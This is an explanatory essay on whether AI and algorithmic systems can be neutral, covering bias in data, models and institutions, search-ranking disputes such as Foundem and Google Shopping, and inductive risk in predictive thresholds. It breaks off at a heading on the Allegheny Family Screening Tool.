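# Can AI systems be neutral? Algorithmic neutrality and the sources of bias in people, data, models and institutions

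## What is being claimed when an AI system is called neutral?

Algorithmic neutrality is the idea that a computer system can rank, predict, sort or answer without favouring anyone's values or interests. The idea matters in practice because employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use such systems for decisions that people used to make alone, often on the ground that machines lack human prejudices. Researchers have argued since the 1990s that a system can reflect its builders' choices, the history in its records and the habits of the organisation that runs it. Whether that makes neutrality impossible or only difficult depends largely on which of several meanings of the word is being used.

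### The dispute

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) collects statements in which the heads of the largest technology companies claim or promise neutrality for their systems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote to a congressional committee in 2024, "My goal is to be neutral", referring to both his political donations and Meta's policing of posts. Elon Musk wrote in 2022, the year he bought Twitter, that the site had to be "politically neutral" to deserve public trust. Some staff seem to have believed in their company's neutrality too. Interviews with 51 Facebook employees in 2018 found a belief in the company as an open, neutral platform that was "almost like a religious tenet".

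Critics deny just as flatly that these systems are neutral. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, said in 2017 that there is "no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm". Safiya Noble and Kate Crawford, who study technology and power, have written much the same about big data and artificial intelligence. Pope Francis said in 2024 that the algorithm is "neither objective nor neutral", and his successor, Leo, returned to the theme in June 2026, as Welch reported in *The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* (2026). The latest complaint comes from the American right. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance called political bias in AI models a threat to free speech, as Zimmermann reported in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026). Vance alleged that the makers of nearly every major AI model hold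 secular and progressive views and build them into the answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

It would be a mistake to line these people up on two sides. O'Neil's word is "morally" and Musk's is "politically", and both could be right. At least four different claims go by the name of neutrality:

- A tool has no values; only its users do.
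- A machine has no prejudice and treats like cases alike.
- A system serves its stated aim and nothing else.
- A system takes no political side.

### Four claims under one word

In his testimony, Pichai conflated two of these. He acknowledged political complaints from both sides of the aisle, but his answer was about relevance: Google goes by the keyword and by what it can assess as the most relevant information. Phillips-Brown builds on that answer to define a system as neutral only if no value outside its aim affects its results. A search engine could fully meet that standard and still send more readers to one party than to another, because that party's pages were more relevant to what people typed.

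It is hard even to measure whether an AI system takes a political side. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Gothenburg had six large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write about 107 political issues. The models produced just over 148,000 texts across 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to social media posts, and the researchers compared the positions in them with those of the parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favoured no single party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, from Musk's company xAI, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. These results don't refute Vance, because the middle of the Swedish parliament might seem quite progressive to someone in Alabama, and part of the accusation is about what developers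 believe, which can't be determined by counting texts.

The claim that tools have no values, which philosophers call the neutrality thesis, is much older than AI. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, take as its main defence a 2014 paper by Joseph Pitt, whose title borrows the slogan that guns don't kill, people kill. Pitt argues first that nobody can perceive a value in an artefact. Someone who inspects a bridge, however closely, finds only matter. His second argument is that values belong to decisions. Holding a value means endorsing some state of affairs and acting on that endorsement, which a bridge cannot do. Critics of the thesis cite the bridges of the New York planner Robert Moses, which the philosopher Langdon Winner presented as racist by design (other scholars dispute the story). On Pitt's view, even if the story is true, it is evidence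 only of Moses's values.

Swoboda and Lauwaert answer both arguments. People who call a technology value-laden mean that its design by itself gives good reason to expect results in line with some value, not that the value can be seen by inspecting it. As for decisions, an AI system does select among options, and to do so it has to rank them, which people do using their values. They are writing about artificial agents, systems that pursue a goal without a person supervising each step, and they cite tests in text-based games where agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

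Pitt could reply that the agent still endorses nothing, and that its ranking is the designers' endorsement written in code. That may be right, but it gives up the part of the thesis a company would want, that whoever uses the product is responsible for the outcome, because the designers' values were built into the product.

The remaining claim is that a machine has no prejudice, and it has some truth to it. Danks and London note in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) that a self-driving car cannot fall asleep at the wheel. Similarly, a scoring program cannot dislike anyone. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a strong version of the claim in 2020, writing that learning algorithms are formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status" and can no more be racist than y = ax + b can.

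*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) compares the claim that algorithms cannot be biased with another belief held by many AI researchers, including Domingos, that the human mind is itself an algorithm. Together these imply that people cannot be biased, which is plainly false. The paper proposes limiting the claim to social bias, and to general learning algorithms before they are given any data. This narrower claim is plausible but very weak. The formula y = ax + b contains no information about anyone until a and b have values, but employers and banks only use it once they do.

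### How a learned system is made

So where do a and b come from? Suppose a company wants a program to choose which job applicants to interview. (The company and its numbers are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

1. Choose a target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. The company wants good employees, but no database has a column for that. It settles on whether a new hire's manager gave a high rating after the first year. The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the company cares about.
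2. Collect examples. The personnel department pulls the files of 1,000 past hires, 900 men and 100 women, and decides what to record about each: years of experience, a test score, any gap in employment. Applicants whom the company turned down are missing, because nobody knows how they would have done.
3. Label the examples. Each file gets a 1 if the manager's rating was high and a 0 if it was not. The labels are the managers' opinions in numerical form.
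4. Fit a model. A simple one multiplies each recorded fact by a weight and adds up the results: score = b + w₁ × experience + w₂ × test + w₃ × gap. The computer then searches for the weights that make some measure of error as small as possible, for instance the average of (label − score)² over all the files. Nobody types in the weights, but somebody chose the form of the equation and the measure of error.
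5. Set a threshold. Say the company interviews everyone who scores above 0.6. A higher threshold wastes fewer interviews and turns away more people who would have done well. Nothing in the fitted equation determines where the line should go.
6. Put the system to use. Recruiters see the scores and follow them, or don't. The people they hire become examples for the next version.

Developers train chatbots through a similar but longer process. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and later rounds of training usually draw on people's judgements of which answers are better.

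The finished hiring model treats like cases alike, in that two applicants with the same experience, test score and employment gap always get the same score. Most interview panels are less consistent. But the personnel department determined which cases count as alike when it chose what to record. The file records gaps but not the reasons for them, so the model treats a year out for chemotherapy the same as a year out for travelling.

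### Statistical, moral and legal bias

Domingos and his critics also mean different things by "bias". Danks and London define it as deviation from a standard, which need not be bad. An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from the true value in the population, a judgement is morally biased if it deviates from a moral norm, and a decision is legally biased if it deviates from what the law requires. The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may have a model that is statistically unbiased for driving in Pittsburgh but badly biased for driving in the United States as a whole.

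Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that the definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from a standard of performance, but nobody calls the crime or the failed tryout biased. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, on which bias breaks a symmetry that matters in the context, such as the equal chances of a fair coin's two sides or the equal treatment of two groups. The objection is fair, but requiring the departure to be *systematic*, as Kelly also does, at least excludes one-off failures. Danks and London's demand that anyone who alleges bias should state the standard still holds. A workable definition of bias is therefore a systematic departure from a stated standard, which leaves open whether the departure is bad.

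The hiring model can meet one standard of neutrality and fail another. Suppose that men and women at the company do equally good work, but managers give high ratings to 60% of the men and only 45% of the women. A model whose scores average 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women predicts the ratings correctly on average for both groups, so it has no statistical bias relative to them. It will still pass over women because managers underrated the women who previously worked there.

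The bias in this case is statistical after all, since the ratings misstate the quality of the work, and a better target variable would fix it. But the ratings could also be accurate, if the women did worse because the company sent only men on training courses. The scores would then match actual performance and have no statistical bias, yet the company would be marking women down for a disadvantage it had created. Someone might still defend the practice because the company needs people who can do the job now, but the disagreement would be moral, and more accurate data would not settle it.

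The law adds another standard. A statute may forbid an employer to use sex as an input even when sex helps predict the outcome. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between two biases, because the developer departs from the legal standard by using the variable and from the statistical standard by leaving it out. They also discuss a harder case, in which a trait predicts performance and nobody would object to using it, but it is difficult to measure and is correlated with gender. They leave open whether the employer may use gender as a proxy for the trait.

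Developers sometimes want a statistical bias. Danks and London give the example of a system for allocating health care, which will affect how healthy different groups are in future. If the present distribution of care is unjust, the developers might deliberately train the system on data that reflect the distribution they would like to see. Another example is an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing at apparent combatants near a protected historical site. The module is meant to skew the weapon's decisions away from those its other calculations would produce.

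### Accuracy, objectivity and fairness

People often treat neutrality as another word for one of these three, and it is not the same as any of them.

An answer can be accurate and still take sides. For example, a chatbot could answer every question about a disputed tax with true statements about what it costs and never mention what it pays for. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that truthfulness is not enough for neutrality. A process can also be impartial without being accurate, as when an employer chooses interviewees by lottery. The lottery would show no prejudice against any applicant, but it would predict nothing about how well they would do the job.

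Stray thinks objectivity is too incoherent a concept to be useful, since people use the word to mean balance, fairness and other things. One of its meanings is clear, though, which is that the result doesn't depend on who does the measuring. The hiring model is objective in that sense, because any recruiter who enters the same facts gets the same score, but the score still reflects the managers' low opinion of women.

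Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, argues that no system built from human knowledge can be neutral, because all knowledge is situated, meaning that it comes from people with a particular history and position. Lockwood adds that a system without any such leanings would be bad, because society's condemnation of human trafficking is a leaning too. The claim that no system is neutral may well be true, but it applies equally to a model that marks women down and to a repaired model that doesn't, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer the repaired one. Lockwood proposes making a system's biases visible and open to challenge, which seems sensible, though people who challenge a bias will need some standard to appeal to.

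Phillips-Brown argues that a system can also be fair without being neutral, using a comparison with positive action in British law, which allows an employer with two equally qualified applicants to favour the one from a disadvantaged group. A hiring program that broke ties this way would not be neutral, because it would be applying a value other than the search for good employees, but it would presumably sometimes be fair. In those cases, a neutral program that never broke ties this way would be unfair.

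### Four levels at which bias can enter

Saying that a system is biased relative to some standard does not explain where the bias came from. Discussions of bias commonly divide its sources into individual people, data and institutions.

Individual bias is a skew in the judgement of a particular developer, labeller, decision-maker or user. Examples include a manager who underrates women and a recruiter who overrides a hiring program only when it recommends an older candidate. Most people think of this kind of bias first, and it is the kind that automation is supposed to remove.

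Data bias can mean that what a dataset records differs systematically from what people take it to represent, as when the company treats managers' ratings as a record of good work. It can also mean that the dataset accurately records an unjust past, as when the ratings are right and the training courses went to men.

An organisation's ordinary rules and practices can also put a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. This is called institutional bias. If the company offers training courses only in the evenings, when most of the women on its staff have to collect their children, the women can fall behind even if nobody at the company thinks less of them.

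These three do not cover model bias, a disparity that comes from the choice of model, objective or training method and not from errors in the data. A model can treat groups differently even when its data are sound and nobody involved has done anything prejudiced. Bridewell and colleagues point out that if the true relationship is y = x² and the developer fits a straight line, the predictions will be wrong however much data the developer collects.

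In the hiring example, suppose the ratings are fair, gaps in employment are equally common among men and women, and people without gaps do equally well regardless of sex. A gap lowers a man's chance of a high rating by 30 percentage points but makes no difference to a woman's. The model has a single weight for gaps, and 900 of the 1,000 files belong to men. The weights that minimise average squared error will put the penalty at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 points, which is nearly right for men but 27 points too harsh on every woman with a gap. Collecting more files from women would not fix this. With equal numbers, the penalty would be 15 points, which is too lenient on men and still too harsh on women. To get both groups right, the model needs a separate weight for women's gaps. That requires using sex as an input, which the law may prohibit.

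## Can a system be guided by its stated aim alone?

Suppose the company fixes everything that was wrong with its hiring model. Managers now rate men and women fairly, everyone gets the same training, and the model has a separate weight for women's employment gaps. Phillips-Brown argues that the program still isn't neutral, because something other than the search for good employees affects who gets an interview. On this argument, the idea of a good employee is not precise enough to put every pair of applicants in order. The final version of the argument, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, is mainly about search engines, which people have been accusing of bias for about twenty years.

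### Foundem and search neutrality

In 2005 Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site. On June 26, 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. At least one search specialist blamed the way Foundem had built its pages. The business never recovered the traffic. The Raffs began campaigning for "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should rank pages by relevance alone, and their complaint eventually led to a European fine of €2.42 billion.

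Applying Phillips-Brown's definition of neutrality to search, with relevance as the aim, gives the Raffs' principle. The definition comes from the philosophy of science. If science aims at truth, a scientist who hides evidence that a virus came from a laboratory is not doing neutral research, even if the motive is to prevent a war. A tour guide who takes visitors to shops that pay a commission isn't neutral either, nor is a photocopier designed not to copy banknotes.

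Google also aims to make money. If profit counted as part of the aim, then ranking its own products higher would be neutral. Phillips-Brown follows the philosopher Jessie Munton in separating what a search engine is for from what its owner wants from it. Today's search engines belong to companies that seek a profit, but making a profit is not part of a search engine's task. This distinction works well for search engines and photocopiers, but less well where people dispute what a system is for, as they do with social media feeds, because they will then also dispute which values are external to it.

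### Why relevance does not settle the order

Suppose someone types "hurricane" into a search engine that has to rank two pages. One is long and covers how hurricanes form, Hurricane Hortense (an unremarkable storm) and forest fires. The other is short and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. Phillips-Brown names four dimensions of relevance, and says there are no doubt more: whether a page is about the topic, how salient its subject matter is, how similar its other topics are to the one searched for, and how much information it gives. The Hortense page is more informative, but the Katrina page covers a more salient storm, and tornadoes are more like hurricanes than forest fires are.

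To produce a ranking, the engine has to combine these dimensions somehow. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

| | Aboutness | Salience | Similarity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hortense page | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Katrina page | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

With equal weights, the Katrina page wins by 6.25 to 5.5. If informativeness counts double, the Hortense page wins by 6.2 to 5.6. An engineer can defend either weighting, and looking harder at the concept of relevance won't show which is correct. The whole argument then runs as follows:

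1. A search engine is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects how it ranks pages.
2. Relevance has several dimensions, and no weighting of them is privileged.
3. Some pages are therefore incomparable. Neither is more relevant than the other, and they are not equally relevant either.
4. The engine must still put one above the other, so something other than relevance has to rank them.
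5. Values outside the aim therefore play a role, and no search engine can be neutral.

The same thing happens when a system has two aims. American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial, and Phillips-Brown imagines one that combines the chance that a defendant will reoffend if released with the chance that they will fail to appear in court. Say that Adams has a 30% chance of reoffending and a 10% chance of fleeing, while Brown's chances are 25% and 14%. With equal weights Adams scores 20 and Brown 19.5, so Adams is the greater risk. If flight gets 60% of the weight, Adams scores 18 and Brown 18.4. These percentages could be exactly right and the order would still be open, because neither prediction contains any information about how much a missed court date matters compared with a new crime. (Thresholds leave a similar gap, and the argument as a whole parallels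 one that Richard Rudner made about science in 1953.)

### Could the searcher's purpose fix the weighting?

One reply is that relevance depends on what the searcher wants. The story goes that a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. If two people typed the priest's question into a search engine, one with each meaning in mind, different pages would be relevant to each.

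Phillips-Brown accepts this, and also that some purposes settle the weighting completely. But a child who is curious about hurricanes may have no particular fact in mind. Her purpose is to explore, and that doesn't determine whether a famous storm should count for more than a detailed explanation. Many searches are probably a bit like hers.

A rival account of relevance makes this answer less secure. In *Speech Engines*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2014) treats a search engine as an adviser to its user, and a relevant result as one that helps her achieve her own goals in looking for information. What she finds relevant is a matter of taste, but the engine's ranking is an estimate of that taste, and it can be right or wrong, like a weather forecast. Engines make the estimate by measuring how satisfied people are with their results and extrapolating to new queries. On this account,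 it hardly matters that the child has no plan, because she would still be happier with one page than with the other, and the engine can try to predict which.

This would replace four dimensions with a single quantity, which is an advance, but the engine has to respond to many people who type the same word. Suppose 60% of those who search for "hurricane" would be slightly happier with the Katrina page and 40% would be much happier with the Hortense page. An engine that serves the majority should put Katrina first, while one that maximises total satisfaction might put Hortense first. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would not determine which goal to choose. Personalised results would reduce the problem, but only as far as the engine can tell its users apart. Grimmelmann points out that people click on promising results that turn out to be worthless, so someone also has to decide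 whether to count the click or the later disappointment.

### Could the engine choose at random?

If relevance can't choose between two pages, perhaps a coin can. Phillips-Brown answers with a newspaper that has room to interview one presidential candidate out of two Democrats and four Republicans, and commits to choosing at random. There are several ways to do this:

| | Each Democrat | Each Republican | Democrats together | Republicans together |
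|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the six names | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Draw a party, then a name | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the newspaper draws from all six names, it treats the candidates equally but favours the Republicans as a party. If it draws a party first, it treats the parties equally but gives each Democrat twice the chance of each Republican. It can't treat both candidates and parties equally. It could also draw by sex or race. Tossing a coin to choose between the two lotteries doesn't help, because each Democrat would then have a 5/24 chance and each Republican 7/48, so neither the candidates nor the parties would have equal chances.

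A search engine that shuffled incomparable pages would face the same choice. If it gave every page an equal chance, a party could improve its odds by splitting one interview across ten pages.

The newspaper example shows that no lottery is even-handed in every respect. It doesn't quite show that a *value* must enter, which is what the definition of neutrality requires. A programmer who orders incomparable pages alphabetically by address may have no opinion about any of them. Phillips-Brown could reply that convenience is a value, but then almost any reason for doing anything would be one. A better reply is that relevance didn't settle which rule to use, so the programmer is responsible for choosing this one, whether or not anybody had an interest in the resulting ranking. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion about responsibility rather than values.

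### Does the argument need incomparability?

Most philosophers who write about concepts with several dimensions accept that such concepts produce incomparability. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl disagreed in 2023, arguing that of any two things we can rank by some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. If they are right, either one of the hurricane pages is more relevant or the two are exactly tied. An engineer who tried in good faith to find the true weighting and got it wrong would be making a mistake about relevance. No external value need be involved, except perhaps to break exact ties, which would presumably be rare.

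So the impossibility claim depends on incomparability, at least where the aim is a single concept such as relevance. Even if the claim fails, little changes in practice, because nobody knows the true weighting or how to test for it. The engineers still have to pick one, and if they picked the one that makes the most money, nobody could show that they had misjudged relevance. The objection also applies less to the detention score. There may be a fact about whether Adams or Brown is more suitable for detention, but it would be a moral or legal fact, and a system that aims only to make two predictions has no access to it.

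### Are only the close calls open?

A defender of neutral search could accept all this but say it affects only a few toss-ups. Phillips-Brown agrees that many cases are not open. For someone who searches for LeBron James, a page about the basketball player is more relevant on every dimension than a philosopher's professional website, so any weighting will rank it higher. A program that sorts files by date may have no open cases.

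Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways an external value can affect a ranking. It *overrides* the aim when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and it *supplements* the aim when it decides between pages whose relevance is incomparable. An engine can always avoid overriding, but it cannot avoid supplementing. "Search neutrality is impossible" is therefore a weaker claim than it appears. An engine could follow relevance wherever pages can be compared and still count as non-neutral because of how it orders the rest.

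The argument doesn't establish how often relevance alone determines which of two pages should rank higher, which is an empirical question. A rough calculation suggests that the open cases may not be rare. If pages' scores on the four dimensions were unrelated to each other, the chance that one of two pages scored higher on all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. In reality the scores are surely related, and a page that scores much higher on three dimensions may be more relevant overall, so the true share of settled cases is higher. Incomparable pages also need not be nearly tied. Adding a paragraph on wind speeds to the Hortense page would improve it, but it would still rank below the Katrina page if the dimensions were weighted equally and above it if informativeness counted double.

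Small differences in rank matter a great deal to page owners. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced the Google Shopping fine, reports that the top result on a desktop gets about 35% of all clicks on ordinary results and the first result on page two gets about 1%. Moving the top result to third place cuts its clicks by about half, and this drop can't be due to relevance because the page stays the same.

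### The Google Shopping case

The European Commission objected that Google treated its own comparison-shopping service better than rival services. When Google wanted to show results from its own service, it put them at or near the top of the page. It ranked rivals with its ordinary algorithms, which included criteria that demoted them, and exempted its own service from those algorithms. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. The Commission found that traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom since the practice began, while traffic to certain rival sites there had suddenly dropped by 85%.

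Phillips-Brown uses this as the main example of overriding, in which Google's financial interests took priority over relevance. That is a natural reading, but the Commission said in its announcement that Google applied one procedure to itself and another to everyone else, not that Google's shopping results were less relevant than its rivals'. If some of the rival pages were incomparable with Google's own in relevance, Google's interests were supplementing relevance in those cases and overriding it in others. An outsider would find it very hard to tell these cases apart.

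The Commission's order required Google to apply the same processes and methods to rival services as to its own, and a regulator can check that without a theory of relevance. Google appealed twice and lost, with the final judgment in September 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) that a dominant company that favours its own products does not always break competition law, but that Google's conduct did, given the market and the circumstances.

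The US Federal Trade Commission had investigated similar search bias by Google and closed the investigation in January 2013 without taking action. It reasoned that Google had introduced its own maps, flights and other specialised content mainly to answer users' queries better. Grimmelmann thinks this approach was mostly right. In effect, the American agency asked whether Google was pursuing the aim of a search engine, while the European one asked whether Google treated itself and its rivals alike. A company could pass the American test and fail the European one by favouring its own service, if that service was what most users wanted.

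### Two kinds of scepticism

Before the European fine, Grimmelmann (2010) argued in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* that the demand for neutral search was muddled. The paper examined eight meanings campaigners had given the phrase and found none that would lead to sensible regulation. Treating all websites equally makes no sense, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. Requiring relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce. Requiring objectively good results is worse, because it means telling people what they should read. Grimmelmann's summary, *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), adds that spammers would welcome a rule that made Google use one fully transparent algorithm.

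Foundem's evidence didn't impress Grimmelmann either. The Raffs pointed out that Yahoo ranked them highly. Grimmelmann replied, in a passage that appears in Goldman (2011), *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”*, that Yahoo may have been the one that was wrong. This is a good point about one website. If relevance doesn't settle the order of many pages, a disagreement between two engines doesn't prove that either has cheated.

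A company called Search King sued Google after its PageRank, a measure of a page's importance, dropped from 8 to 4. Google answered that its rankings were subjective opinions, and in 2003 a United States court agreed and gave them constitutional protection. Google has not been consistent about this. Grimmelmann notes that Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, complained in 2012 that the search box suggested "escort" after her name. Google replied that its suggestions were the result of "several objective factors".

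By 2014 Grimmelmann did have a standard to offer. *Speech Engines* argues that a ranking can be dishonest, even though nobody can prove it objectively wrong. On this view, Google deceives people if it knows that most of them would rather see one site and shows them another. Overriding, as Phillips-Brown defines it, will often be dishonest in this sense. Such dishonesty is hard to prove, because an outsider would have to find out what Google knew.

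The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued in 2014 that accusing a search algorithm of bias implies that an unbiased judgement of relevance is available, when none is. Phillips-Brown replies that in many cases one plainly is available, as with LeBron James. Safiya Noble found that search engines returned sexualised results for "black girls" even to people who weren't looking for sexual content. An engine could avoid doing that, and nobody needs a complete theory of relevance to say so.

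Gillespie's point is stronger where pages are incomparable. Every possible ranking of those pages reflects some outside value, or at least a choice that relevance didn't dictate, so it is no objection to a particular ranking that it does so. But one can still object to the particular value. The need to settle open cases somehow would not justify a search engine settling all of them in favour of its advertisers.

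### Global and local neutrality

No system can be free of all external values, so a company that wants to call itself neutral has to claim something narrower. Phillips-Brown distinguishes global neutrality, which excludes all external values, from local neutrality, which excludes only values of a particular kind. A search engine is locally neutral about politics if no political value affects its rankings. This is possible, and it is presumably what most people mean when they ask a technology company to be neutral.

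European law now requires something close to local neutrality from Google. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranks the services of Google's parent company, Alphabet, including those for shopping, flights, trains and lodging, more favourably than other companies' services. The decision applies Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, which covers how a designated platform ranks its own services. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the decision covers nine services and that the fine was €460 million. So far the decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google shows above its results.

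Local neutrality is less of an achievement than it might seem. Phillips-Brown describes a search engine whose operators have no political motives and give salience a heavy weight because users generally want to read about things they have heard of. The P Party, a small party struggling to become known, ranks low because few people have heard of it, and its low ranking keeps it obscure. The operators could just as well have given salience less weight, so the P Party has grounds for complaint even though nobody was trying to hurt it. Small businesses such as Foundem are in the same position.

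The Q Party's pages also rank low, but the party has no such complaint, because its pages are less relevant and would rank low however the operators weighted the dimensions. A usable test is therefore to vary the weights within the range that a reasonable person could defend and see whether the disadvantage goes away.

But many parties will have grounds to complain under this test. If the operators reduce the weight on salience to help the P Party, the big parties drop in the rankings and can object just as fairly that the old weights were defensible. Phillips-Brown suspects that every weighting favours somebody politically. If so, the P Party is entitled to an explanation of why the operators chose these weights, but not to different weights. A search company that says only that it keeps politics out of its rankings has not given that explanation.

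### Is neutrality worth having?

Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. A search engine that refuses to return sexual images of children rightly overrides relevance, since some users are looking for those images. When pages that discourage suicide are incomparable in relevance with pages that explain how to do it, an engine that ranks the discouraging pages first supplements relevance with the value of saving lives. A neutral engine, if one were possible, would do neither and would be worse as a result.

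Google's handling of antisemitic sites is a harder case. It has been criticized for showing them to American users who search for "jew", and for withholding them from German users. Withholding them overrides relevance for users who want such sites. Grimmelmann thinks that deciding what people should see seriously intrudes on their autonomy, and the German government disagrees. Phillips-Brown takes no side, but says the dispute is about how much relevance matters when it conflicts with social justice. Even self-interest is not always unfair. If forty search engines each had under 3% of the market and openly promoted their own products, users who disliked this could use a different one.

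This is convincing as an account of what makes a particular ranking good or bad, but neutrality could still be a good rule to impose on a powerful company. People want referees to ignore their own loyalties, and not to consider whether favouring one side might be for the best in a particular match. A rule requiring Google to ignore its own interests is easier to check than one requiring it to apply good values, which would also leave Google to decide which values are good. This is probably the best case for neutrality, and it supports local neutrality on matters where the operator can't be trusted. Phillips-Brown could accept all of it, because it justifies neutrality by its results.

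### When the aim itself takes a side

So far we have taken the system's aim for granted. In 2023 the US Supreme Court heard a case where the aim was arguably the problem. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom ISIS gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube recommended ISIS videos. One issue was whether Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covers recommendations.

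Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the algorithm was neutral because it worked the same way for everyone. Someone interested in pilaf from Uzbekistan gets videos about that, and someone interested in ISIS gets videos about ISIS. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave a contrasting example, of a company that worked with ISIS on an algorithm to find recruits, and called that "more a collusion in the creation than a neutral algorithm". Phillips-Brown points out that both justices were assuming the aim-based definition. The system is supposed to serve users' interests, and it stops being neutral when somebody else's purposes get in. (The Court disposed of the case without ruling on Section 230.)

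Someone might object to YouTube precisely because it treats ISIS videos like cookery videos. YouTube could not answer this objection by pursuing its aim more faithfully, because a system that recommends whatever interests people will be more useful to extremists than one that recommends, say, what a librarian would. Phillips-Brown acknowledges in a footnote that an aim may favour some groups or ways of life over others without anyone intending it, and cites Langdon Winner's 1980 essay on whether artefacts have politics. One of Winner's examples is a mechanical tomato harvester. Its designers wanted to pick tomatoes efficiently, but it favoured large farms over small ones.

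The footnote also cites the political philosopher Alan Patten, who asked in 2011 what it would mean for a liberal state to be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. Patten distinguishes neutrality of aim, where the state doesn't set out to promote any way of life, from neutrality of effects, where its policies don't help some more than others. ("Aim" here means the state's intentions, whereas Phillips-Brown's "aim" is what a system is for.) The tomato harvester and the search engine that buried the P Party may well have been neutral in aim, but neither was neutral in effects.

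We cannot expect a system that ranks things to have neutral effects, since somebody always comes last. But it is still reasonable to ask why a company chose an aim with those effects. In 2016, when critics accused Facebook of political bias, the executive in charge of its news feed answered that the company wanted to show people what interested them most and did not want to add its own point of view. This does not answer people who object to that aim because they believe a news feed should keep people informed.

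## Can a prediction be free of value judgements?

Prediction is the strongest case for neutrality. A search engine has to put one page above another, but a system that only estimates how likely something is doesn't have to favour anything. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain isn't taking sides between a farmer who needs rain and a couple who are getting married outdoors. If it rains on about 30% of the days that get this forecast, the farmer and the couple can both rely on the forecast and decide for themselves what to do. A developer could say the same about a program that estimates the chance that a child will come to harm. The best-known objection to this argument comes from a debate in the 1950s about whether science could be free of values.

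### The argument from inductive risk

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even a perfect scientist makes value judgements. He thought most other arguments that science involves values were weak. Scientists choose problems they care about, and they have prejudices, but a defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a problem comes before the research and that a perfect scientist would set the prejudices aside.

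Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and that is an ethical question. We would want to be very confident before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we could accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

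Statisticians make this kind of decision openly when they pick a significance level. At the 5% level, about one in twenty trials of ineffective drugs will wrongly show an effect. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in such cases inductive risk, because induction is reasoning that goes beyond the evidence.

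### From costs to a threshold

A little algebra makes the argument exact. Suppose a child-welfare agency gets a call about a family and has to decide whether to investigate. Let p be the probability that the child will come to serious harm if nobody steps in. Investigating a family whose child was safe is a false alarm, or false positive, and leaving a child in danger is a miss, or false negative. Let C_FP and C_FN measure how bad these two mistakes are, with correct decisions counted as zero.

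- If the agency investigates, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If it doesn't, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

Investigating is therefore better when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the agency should investigate when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A family with a probability of 0.2 will get a visit only in the second case. For 100 such families, investigating them all means 80 needless investigations, and investigating none means that 20 children come to harm. Two people could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the agency should investigate.

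The formula isn't morally neutral either, because it allows enough prevented harm to outweigh the harm of a needless investigation. Someone who thinks the state should not enter a home without solid evidence against those particular parents would reject the calculation, whatever weights it used.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

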